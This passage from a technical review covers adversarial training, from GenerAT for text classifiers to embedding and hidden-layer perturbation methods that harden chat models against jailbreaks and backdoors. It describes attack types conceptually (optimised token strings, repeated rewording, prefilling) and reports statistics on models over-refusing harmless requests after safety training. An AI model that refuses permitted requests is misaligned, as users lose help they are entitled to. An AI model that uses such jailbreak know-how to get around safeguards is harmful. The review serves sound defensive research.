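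Word attacks are also an imperfect standard, as the filtering of AdvGLUE showed. In the Tiger Woods example, TextFooler replaced "majors", meaning golf tournaments, with "commandant". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined human ratings of individual substitutions with a probability calculation, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks analysed did not preserve meaning. A defence can therefore raise accuracy under attack without making the model better at recognising paraphrases.

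Tamber and colleagues more recently found a similar difference between the two methods outside text classification, in models that rerank search results. Training with embedding perturbations produced the lowest loss on clean data of any method they tried. It also raised the average number of simple character and word edits an attacker needed from 122 to 168, but training on such edits raised it to 270.

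Small vector changes cannot reproduce attacks that add text. Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages and measured how often the reranker scored the passage higher as a result. This happened 21.1% of the time with ordinary training, 20.1% with embedding perturbation and 0.2% when the training data included inserted sentences.

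## GenerAT: a generator that writes the altered words

Zhao and Mao (2023) designed GenerAT, described in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, to produce real words, as word-level attacks do, with the speed of embedding perturbation. Word-level attacks may query the model hundreds or thousands of times to find a single altered example. GenerAT computes a perturbation from the gradient in the usual way, then gives it to a second language model that writes replacement words.

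GenerAT needs no extra model for this, because it builds on DeBERTa-v3-large, a later version of DeBERTa that is pre-trained differently, by replaced-token detection. During pre-training, a generator fills in blanks in a text, and a larger network, the discriminator, learns to tell which tokens the generator has replaced. Developers normally fine-tune only the discriminator. GenerAT uses the discriminator as the classifier and keeps the generator to alter the training text.

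### From a gradient to a new sentence

For each batch of training examples, the program does the following:

1. It runs the classifier on the original text and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings.
2. It turns the gradient into a perturbation η with the fast gradient sign method, using embeddings normalised for stability.
3. It blanks out some of the tokens at random.
4. It adds η to the embeddings of the text with blanks and runs the generator on the result. The generator gives every word in the vocabulary a probability for each blank.
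5. It draws a word for each blank from these probabilities and puts it into the original text.
6. It trains the classifier on the original and the altered text.

Step 4 is possible because the generator and the classifier share one embedding table, so a perturbation computed for one can be applied to the other's input.

In Zhao and Mao's example, the original text is "I enjoy this funny film", labelled "positive". The program blanks out "enjoy", "funny" and "film", and the generator fills the gaps to give "I like this funny movie", restoring "funny" and changing the other two words.

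The gradient is only loosely connected to the words the generator chooses. Adding the perturbation η to the classifier's own input would raise the classifier's loss. But the generator has only learnt to fill blanks, not to respond to a shifted embedding with a word that misleads the classifier. TextFooler tests each candidate word on the model under attack. GenerAT skips that check, which saves a great deal of time, but Zhao and Mao do not report how often the replacements raise the loss.

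GenerAT has a generator and a discriminator, but unlike the generator in a generative adversarial network, its generator does not learn from whether it fools the discriminator. No parameters change during the attack, and the training step that follows updates only the classifier's side. The generator changes only indirectly, through the shared embedding table. GenerAT is therefore not generative adversarial training in the usual sense given in the opening section.

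The name "generative adversarial training" is also older than GenerAT. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used it in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* for a method that alters images with a generative model, from fine detail up to high-level features. They reported better accuracy on clean images and under attacks not included in training. Zhao and Mao describe GenerAT as the first generative adversarial training framework for robustness, which can be true only for text.

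### The three-part loss

The classifier trains on this loss:

L = L_task + λ₁ · L_PTD + λ₂ · L_SKL

L_task is the ordinary loss on the original text. The other two terms use the altered text, x̂:

L_PTD = −Σᵢ log p(correct verdict on token i | x̂)

L_SKL = D(f(x), f(x̂))

L_PTD is the perturbed-token detection loss. A small extra layer on the classifier predicts whether each token is original or replaced, as in DeBERTa-v3's pre-training. D is the symmetric KL divergence, so L_SKL is SMART's smoothness penalty with reworded text in place of perturbed embeddings. Zhao and Mao set λ₁ to 1.5 and λ₂ to 4.

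Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 95% for "I enjoy this funny film" and 80% for "I like this funny movie". The task loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. The symmetric KL divergence is about 0.23, which becomes 0.93 after weighting. For the detection loss, the correct labels are "replaced" for "like" and "movie" and "original" for the other three words, including "funny", which the generator restored. If the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 80%, the detection loss is 5 × 0.22, or about 1.12, which becomes 1.67 after weighting. The total is about 2.66, almost all of it from the two added terms.

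Only L_task uses the true label, so the altered text needs no label, as in SMART and ALUM. The detection loss provides a separate correct answer for every token, whereas the label gives one answer for the whole text. Embedding perturbation can't provide these per-token answers.

### Results on AdvGLUE

Zhao and Mao tested GenerAT on the public development set of AdvGLUE. The table shows accuracy on the altered questions.

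| Model and training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, Match-Tuning | 51.4 | 41.5 | 35.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 45.7 |
| ChatGPT of early 2023, no task training | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 70.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, plain fine-tuning | 59.2 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 79.0 | 66.9 |
| The same, with generated text and KL term | 62.1 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 83.9 | 71.1 |
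| The same, with detection loss | 65.4 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 67.8 | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| GenerAT (all parts) | 69.6 | 89.7 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 80.1 |

Zhao and Mao write that GenerAT nearly doubles the accuracy of earlier training methods. The best earlier method in their comparison, Match-Tuning, adds a penalty based on other examples in the same batch and scored 45.7. But that score comes from BERT-large, a much older model than the DeBERTa-v3-large used with GenerAT. DeBERTa-v3-large scores 66.9 with plain fine-tuning, so 21.2 points of the difference come from the newer model, and GenerAT's gain over plain fine-tuning of the same model is 13.2 points.

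That is still a large gain for AdvGLUE. When Wang, Xu and colleagues tested robust training methods on the hidden test set, SMART raised RoBERTa-large's average by 3.5 points and FreeLB raised it by 0.3, but SMART lowered BERT-large's by 3.4. CreAT's gain on DeBERTa-large was about two points. Zhao and Mao did not train DeBERTa-v3-large with any of these methods, so there is no comparison of generated words and embedding perturbation on the same model.

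The development set has only 576 questions, 78 of them for QQP, the duplicate-question task. GenerAT's largest gain, 20.4 points on QQP, amounts to 16 questions. The average over the five tasks has a standard error of about two points, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain its gain of 13.2 points.

Tuning is a bigger concern. Zhao and Mao chose λ₁ and λ₂ from 40 combinations by accuracy on one of the adversarial sets, apparently the 81 RTE questions, and the learning rate also varies by task. They therefore tuned at least partly on questions they report results for, and they don't state whether they tuned plain fine-tuning the same way. RTE had the smallest gain of the five, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come mainly from the choice of weights, but 80.1 is probably somewhat optimistic.

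The official AdvGLUE leaderboard would have been a cleaner test of GenerAT. Its hidden test set is not public, as Zhao and Mao point out, but developers can submit a model to be run on it. The highest entry, from July 2022, scored 65.5, compared with 60.9 for DeBERTa-large. GenerAT's 80.1 can't be compared with these scores because it comes from different questions.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

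The ChatGPT scores come from *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which reported them as attack success rates. Zhao and Mao subtracted these from 100 to get accuracies. ChatGPT was given no examples before answering the questions, while Zhao and Mao fine-tuned a separate copy of GenerAT's model on each task, with up to 393,000 training examples. A ten-point lead under those conditions is weak evidence that the smaller model is inherently more robust.

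Zhao and Mao also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a related OpenAI model, with prompts from the same study. It averaged 48.7 with no examples and 51.6 with ten. With no examples, it got 29.5% right on QQP, compared with 82.0% for ChatGPT and about 50% for guessing. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the prompt or with reading the model's answers. Microsoft warns in its code release for the ChatGPT study that the outputs are unstable and need some manual processing. With ten examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher than GenerAT on film-review sentiment (76.8% against 69.6%).

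More recent AdvGLUE scores are hard to compare. Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a web page that tracks benchmark results, has February 2026 entries for two open-weight chat models that researchers had trained further. The best version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7 and the best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3. Some researchers have moved to a successor, AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses it to report how much accuracy falls when the questions are altered.

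By that measure, GenerAT is still much more vulnerable on some tasks than on others. Its accuracy falls by 26.7 points on sentiment, 21.9 on matching questions to answers and 12.9 on MNLI, but by only 1.0 on RTE and not at all on QQP.

### What the ablation leaves open

Generated text with the KL term adds 4.2 points to plain fine-tuning, and detection adds 6.8. Together they add 13.2, slightly more than the sum, so unlike SMART's two penalties on small tasks, they don't appear to be substitutes for each other. The 2.6-point difference between using only detection and using only generated text with the KL term could be due to chance.

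However, the partial versions do not isolate the gradient's effect, because Zhao and Mao removed the KL term along with the generative attack. The detection layer still needs replaced words, which the generator presumably supplied without the perturbation, although Zhao and Mao do not explain this. If so, about half of GenerAT's gain comes from blank-filling with no adversarial element. A run with the full loss but with ε set to zero would show what the gradient contributes. R3F raised the same doubt about SMART.

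Zhao and Mao chose DeBERTa-v3 partly because they expect replaced-token detection to give more robust representations, since the model has to tell apart words with similar meanings. ELECTRA had the same kind of pre-training, yet its AdvGLUE average was 8.5 points below RoBERTa-large's. It did at least as well as RoBERTa on sentiment, duplicate questions and QNLI, but scored only 14.6% on the main version of MNLI, where RoBERTa scored 50.8%. Such pre-training may help with some tasks, but it is evidently not enough on its own.

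The effect of model size is also unclear. With DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, which has 71 million parameters instead of 436 million, GenerAT averaged 56.5. It was close to guessing on sentiment (52.0%) and duplicate questions (50.4%). Zhao and Mao conclude that robustness needs a large enough model. They give no score for the small model with plain fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much GenerAT helped it, if at all.

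On ordinary GLUE questions, GenerAT averaged 92.4%. Zhao and Mao conclude from this that it loses no accuracy on clean text, but here too the comparison omits the plain DeBERTa-v3-large. The original DeBERTa-large averaged 92.7 in the AdvGLUE paper, so a large loss is unlikely, but a loss of a point or two can't be ruled out.

### TextFooler and the cost of training

Zhao and Mao also ran TextFooler against models trained with GenerAT. Accuracy under attack was 75.6% on IMDB, compared with 54.3% for the best earlier defence they list. On AG News it was 44.0%, only 1.6 points above the next best.

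The GenerAT paper takes its scores for other defences from earlier papers, mostly with BERT or RoBERTa as the base model, and gives no score for an undefended DeBERTa-v3-large. Its table lists FreeLB++ at 45.3% on IMDB but leaves the AG News entry blank. In the benchmark described in the previous section, Li and colleagues had measured FreeLB++ at 51.5% on AG News, well above GenerAT's result and with an older base model. The limits on the attacker may have differed, but the AG News results give no reason to prefer generated words to large embedding perturbations.

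GenerAT's speed is a clearer advantage over methods that search for word changes. Each update needs one forward and backward pass to get the gradient, a forward pass through the generator, and training on two versions of the text. That is roughly three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, if a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes. On a single V100, an older data-centre GPU, training took 17 minutes for RTE and almost 44 hours for QQP.

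### Replacements that change the meaning

Most word-level attacks check that the altered text resembles the original, but GenerAT does not. Zhao and Mao left this check out for efficiency, and because they found that automatic similarity measures behave differently across datasets, so someone has to set the threshold by hand.

The paper's examples show the consequences. In one pair of near-duplicate questions, the first asks what would happen if an astronaut died "on ISS" and the second asks what it would be like if an astronaut died aboard the International Space Station. In the altered version, the first question is about dying on Mars and the second about the "International Flight Station", so the right answer has probably changed from "duplicate" to "not duplicate". The KL term still trains the classifier to give both pairs the same answer.

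Other examples have the same problem to varying degrees. In an inference example about drug development, companies working to shorten it "to an average of eight to nine years" become investigators who want to shorten it "from" that average. In a passage about the first large solar distillation plant, "solar" becomes "water", so it is no longer clear that the passage answers the question about solar distillation. The film review keeps its meaning best, since "wildly uneven" becomes "strangely uneven" and the verdict is still negative. A careless substitution can leave sentiment unchanged because sentiment usually depends on several words, but changing a single name or preposition can change whether two questions match.

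AdvGLUE's filtering gives a rough idea of how common such changes are. Of the texts that passed its automatic filters, annotators failed to agree on the label for about 30–40% and agreed that it had changed for roughly another 20–30%. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that attacks decision models with altered text and images, found that many apparent successes disappeared once its creators checked the labels.

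Bad replacements may harm GenerAT less than a method that trains on them with the original label. The detection loss trains the model to detect that "Mars" is out of place, while the KL term trains it to keep its answer the same. But AdvGLUE is poorly suited to revealing any harm, because its filtered items all keep their original label and a model that has learnt to ignore changes to the text will usually be right. Only about a tenth of the hidden test items come from handwritten tests of negation, the order of events and numbers, where a small difference in wording can matter. Zhao and Mao do not report results by type of item. Pairs of texts in which a small edit changes the correct answer would be a better test.

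The GenerAT paper leaves the effect of meaning checks and performance on unfamiliar kinds of text to future research. It also calls for research into how greater robustness affects existing biases, which it did not measure.

### Generators that learn

In the same month as GenerAT, *End-to-end Adversarial Sample Generation for Data Augmentation* (Liu and Sun, 2023) presented a system in which one network learns to steer a paraphrasing model towards sentences that mislead the classifier. Paraphrasing should reduce the risk of turning "ISS" into "Mars", since the paraphrasing model's task is to keep the meaning.

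Much of the recent work concerns detectors of machine-written text, which people try to evade by rewording the text. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) trains a detector and an adversary together. A small network learns to score each token's importance, and the adversary perturbs the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to produce altered text. GenerAT instead picks its tokens at random, so many of its replacements may fall on words that hardly affect the answer.

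*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) also updates both attacker and detector, for cases where labelled text is scarce. With 32 examples on DetectRL, a benchmark for such detectors, its system scored 99.5%, compared with 90.2% for the *Iron Sharpens Iron* system and 86.1% for an ordinary RoBERTa-base. With 64 examples, RoBERTa-base reached 99.4%, which left almost no room for improvement. On this benchmark, a learned attacker therefore helped most when data was scarcest, just as FreeLB and SMART helped most on the small GLUE tasks.

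The choice between real text and perturbed vectors also arises in training detectors of malicious instructions, which are commands hidden in a document that an AI system will read. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) considers training on rewritten documents and, as a shortcut, on small perturbations of the numerical features that represent each document. An attacker could submit the rewritten documents, but the rewriting is heuristic and does not solve a well-defined optimisation problem. GenerAT is similar in that its replacements are real words but are not guaranteed to be the worst ones for the classifier.

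Replaced-token detection can also help after training. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses a pre-trained discriminator to find words that an attacker may have swapped into a text. It neutralises the suspicious words and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes sharply, which would point to an attack. This requires no further training of the discriminator and no changes to the classifier.

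## Continuous adversarial training of chat models

GenerAT and the methods before it mostly train classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. A chat model writes free text, and its developers want it to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A robust chat model still refuses a harmful request when someone disguises it, a tactic known as jailbreaking. Some jailbreaks append a string of tokens that a program has optimised against the model. Others reword the request, often using a second language model to try new versions repeatedly.

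Training on real jailbreaks takes a lot of compute. R2D2, an early defence of this kind, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to update one optimised string. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings of the request instead, which takes 20 passes. They cite FreeLB, SMART and ALUM as forerunners.

### Training a model to refuse

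The main method is continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. The safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The program takes ten steps to search for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply most likely. FreeLB's search, by contrast, only makes the correct answer less likely, without targeting a particular wrong one. For models with seven billion parameters, each token's perturbation can be at most 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length.

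The model then trains on this objective, shown here without the weights on its three terms:

min over θ of E_harmful [ −log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E_ordinary [ −log f(y | x) ]

The first term makes the safe reply more likely under perturbation, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third is the usual loss on unperturbed, ordinary conversations. Without this term, a model could achieve a very low loss by answering every message with "Sorry, I can't do that". Xhonneux and colleagues therefore used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

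The second term can also cause trouble by itself, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The model can keep reducing its loss by making an already unlikely reply even less likely. In early experiments this term dominated training, and some models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues added thresholds beyond which the first two terms have almost no further effect.

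Their other method, CAPO, learns from preference pairs and needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, f₀:

min over θ of E [ (h − 1/(2β))² ]

h = log( f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ) − log( f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) )

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the balance from the harmful reply to the safe one. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, which multiplies the odds of the safe reply by e², or about 7.4. If the original model gave the safe reply twice the probability of the harmful one, the trained model should give it about 15 times the probability, even under perturbation. If the trained model gave it 100 times the probability, h would be 3.9 and the loss about 3.7, so the objective penalises overshooting. This penalty discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything, but only indirectly, because CAPO trains on harmful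 requests alone.

### Results and over-refusal

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and MT-Bench is a ten-point score for conversation. "Harmless answered" is the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. The last two columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered | Optimised strings | Repeated rewording |
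|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| with CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| with CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70.0 | 27.5 |
| with CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| with CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| with CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
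| Zephyr-7B | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| with CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| R2D2 version | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 60.0 |

Embedding perturbation protected every model against optimised strings, although the training data contained none. Protection against rewording was much less reliable.

The perturbation was essential. The same preference training without it changed the success rate of attacks with optimised strings by no more than 2.5 points, while adding a perturbation found in a single search step cut the rate by 62.5 points on Gemma. On GLUE, by contrast, R3F's random noise had worked about as well as a computed perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under optimised strings. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models, all versions of Gemma.

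Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands, so a model can learn to refuse requests because of their grammar rather than their content. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests that began "Could you please". The 40 harmless requests are also blunt commands.

Standard benchmarks can miss this problem. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. A model may refuse far more often with the template. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models in chat format, ordinary Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. CAT's advantage over R2D2 was much smaller on these questions than on the innocent commands.

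### Perturbing hidden layers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied perturbations to the model's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. They argue that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them. They expected perturbations in the hidden layers to act more directly on the source of the behaviour, because these layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do.

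Let h(x) be the hidden representation of a request and g the rest of the network. The search finds the perturbation that best brings out the harmful reply:

δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), ŷ)

The model then learns to give the safe reply anyway, by minimising L(g(h(x) + δ*), y). Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, and only at the positions of the request. For Llama-3-8B they replaced the loss on ordinary conversations with a KL penalty, which generally worked better. The penalty keeps the model's predictions on those conversations close to the original model's.

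| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings succeed | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewording succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the first words of a harmful reply succeeds | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

The last column combines embedding and hidden-layer perturbation, so these figures don't show what the hidden layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbation alone on Llama-2-7B. Perturbing the hidden layers as well raised the share of harmless requests answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Both versions took about nine times the computation of plain refusal training, compared with over 6,500 times for R2D2.

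The method also helped to remove backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases planted during training that make a model behave harmfully. One backdoored model's replies to prompts containing the trigger had a safety score of −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −8.7, and the same training with hidden-layer perturbation raised it to 2.7, even though the training data did not contain the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

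### Combining written and continuous changes

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues used reworded requests as starting points for embedding perturbation in *MixAT* (2025). If R(x) is the set of rewordings of a request x, the search covers

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

CAT explores only the area around the original request, while MixAT also explores the area around rewordings of it. A language model writes the rewordings using 40 persuasion strategies. By default, half the training batches start from a rewording and half from the original request.

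Dékány and colleagues measured worst-case robustness by trying a range of attacks with each of 40 harmful requests and counting the requests for which at least one attack worked. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to provoke it.

| Model | At least one attack works: original | CAT | MixAT | XSTest requests answered: original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
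| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

By this stricter measure, CAT offers little protection and MixAT offers a lot. But three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT also lowered the conversation score from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, below CAT's 65.7. Dékány and colleagues say MixAT makes a better trade-off than earlier methods. This is clearly true on Zephyr, but on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B it depends on how much weight one gives to refusals.

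After Llama-3-8B was trained with MixAT, which combines rewordings with embedding perturbations, at least one attack worked on 25.0% of requests. The figure was 70.0% after training on rewordings alone, and 37.5% after training on rewordings and embedding perturbations in separate batches. Generating the altered examples in advance, from the original model, raised MixAT's figure to 52.5%, so new examples have to be generated as the model changes. Adding some optimised strings to the training data lowered it to 15.0%, but took about eight times as long.

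Dékány and colleagues also retested the released Zephyr versions of CAT and R2D2. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, repeated rewording had succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 60% against R2D2. In the new tests, it succeeded 42.5% of the time against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. Both groups used 40 requests from the same benchmark, so most of this reversal probably comes from how they ran the attack. Hidden-layer training was also hard to reproduce. At least one attack succeeded for 40.0% of requests on the released Llama-3-8B model, but for 67.5% on a version that Dékány and colleagues trained with the public code.

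### WARDEN: more weight on harder examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over harmful requests, so a few requests on which the model fails badly may have little influence. In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which leaves the perturbations alone and changes the averaging:

min over θ of max over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r of [ E_Q(L) − κ · D(Q‖P) ]

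P gives every training example equal weight, and Q is any other set of weights. D is an f-divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ pᵢ · f(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, which Zhang and colleagues use. WARDEN trains on the weighting within distance r of P that makes the loss highest, apart from a small penalty, κ, that keeps the calculation stable.

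The program doesn't need to search through the weightings, because the inner maximum equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + (λ + κ) · log E_P( exp(L / (λ + κ)) ) ]

In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to exp(L / (λ + κ)). Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. With λ + κ = 10, the hardest example gets 29% of the weight, slightly more than the 25% it would get under equal weighting. With λ + κ = 1, it gets 71%.

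Zhang and colleagues either trained λ along with the model or recalculated the best λ at every step. The table shows the average success rate of four attacks and the percentage of Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 innocent requests that each model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success: base | Learned λ | Recalculated λ | Harmless answered: base | Learned λ | Recalculated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
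| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0.0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
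| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – | 90.0 | 100 | – |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the attack success rate fell by more than half and MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 51.5% to 52.4%. On Zephyr, CAPO also cut the attack success rate by nearly half, but the model then refused more than half of the innocent requests. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal on Llama-3-8B but not on Zephyr, where it was larger. Many of the other differences amount to a handful of successful attacks and could be due to chance.

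The reweighting needs careful tuning. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, a fixed λ of 5 gave a success rate of 53.6%, which was worse than no reweighting. The best radius r was about 0.1. Larger values made the model less robust, perhaps because training concentrated on too few examples.

The four attacks were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, optimised strings and jailbreaks evolved by a search program. They did not include repeated rewording by a second language model, which succeeded 70.0% of the time against CAT on Llama-3-8B in the MixAT study. The low attack success rates against CAT in the WARDEN table therefore make it look safer than it is, and it is unclear whether reweighting helps against rewording, CAT's main weakness.

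### Why embedding changes protect against written prompts

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026), Fu and Wang offered a theoretical explanation of why perturbing embeddings during training protects models against adversarial text prompts. They studied a simplified, linear transformer that learns regression tasks from N examples in its prompt. An embedding matrix W converts each example into a vector, and training perturbs these vectors by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them.

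Fu and Wang proved that the model's error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which describe how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Training with a larger ε lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the inputs. Roughly speaking, a limited change to an input becomes a limited change to its embedding, and the model has already trained on such changes.

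The bound also favours singular values of similar size. If they are 2 and 1, the fraction is 17 without perturbation and 8.5 with ε = 1. If both are 1.5, it is 2.0 without perturbation and 1.7 with ε = 1.

The explanation applies less directly to real chat models, because attacks on them are not limited to small changes. Rewording a request can change every token. Fu and Wang also solved a simplified training problem whose loss is an upper limit on the real loss, and their bound does not account for the accuracy that may be lost with a larger ε.

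They used the result to improve CAT with a penalty on uneven singular values:

L_CAT + β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

Here σ̄ is the average singular value. The tests of this method, ER-CAT, covered six models and 100 harmful requests, with each attack tried five times. Utility is the percentage of ordinary instructions for which a judge model chose the tested model's answer over an older OpenAI model's, after correcting for length. Each cell gives the figures for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT.

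| Model | Optimised strings succeed | Repeated rewording succeeds | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
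| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

ER-CAT kept Vicuna far more useful than CAT did, and made Llama-2 more robust with little loss of utility. With ER-CAT, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16 points lower on utility than with CAT and was barely more robust.

However, the comparison is seriously confounded because Fu and Wang gave the loss on harmful requests a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful and slightly less robust. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, and Fu and Wang don't report a run that uses the lower weight without the penalty. The experiments therefore don't show that evening out the singular values helps.

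CAT itself lowered Mistral-7B's utility score, which measures the judged quality of ordinary answers, from 91.0 to 15.8. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests of an earlier Mistral-7B, it had lowered the MMLU score by only 3.6 points. Multiple-choice tests evidently miss much of the damage that adversarial training can do to conversation.

### Refusals and social bias

Measured over-refusal depends on the test. Qwen2.5-32B trained with MixAT answered 90% of the 40 innocent commands but only 47.2% of XSTest. WARDEN's harmlessness scores come from the innocent commands, so they probably understate how often its models would refuse harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

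The main results of these papers on chat models cover attacks, knowledge, conversation and, in most cases, refusals, but do not measure social bias. Over-refusal could be a form of bias if a model refused harmless questions about one religion or nationality more often than the same questions about another. The papers give only overall refusal rates, so they don't show whether this happens.

### NEFTune: random noise for better answers

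All these methods use perturbation to make models refuse. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, used it to improve generalisation during instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. NEFTune is not adversarial training, since it adds random noise and never computes a harmful direction:

X′ = X + (α / √(Ld)) · u

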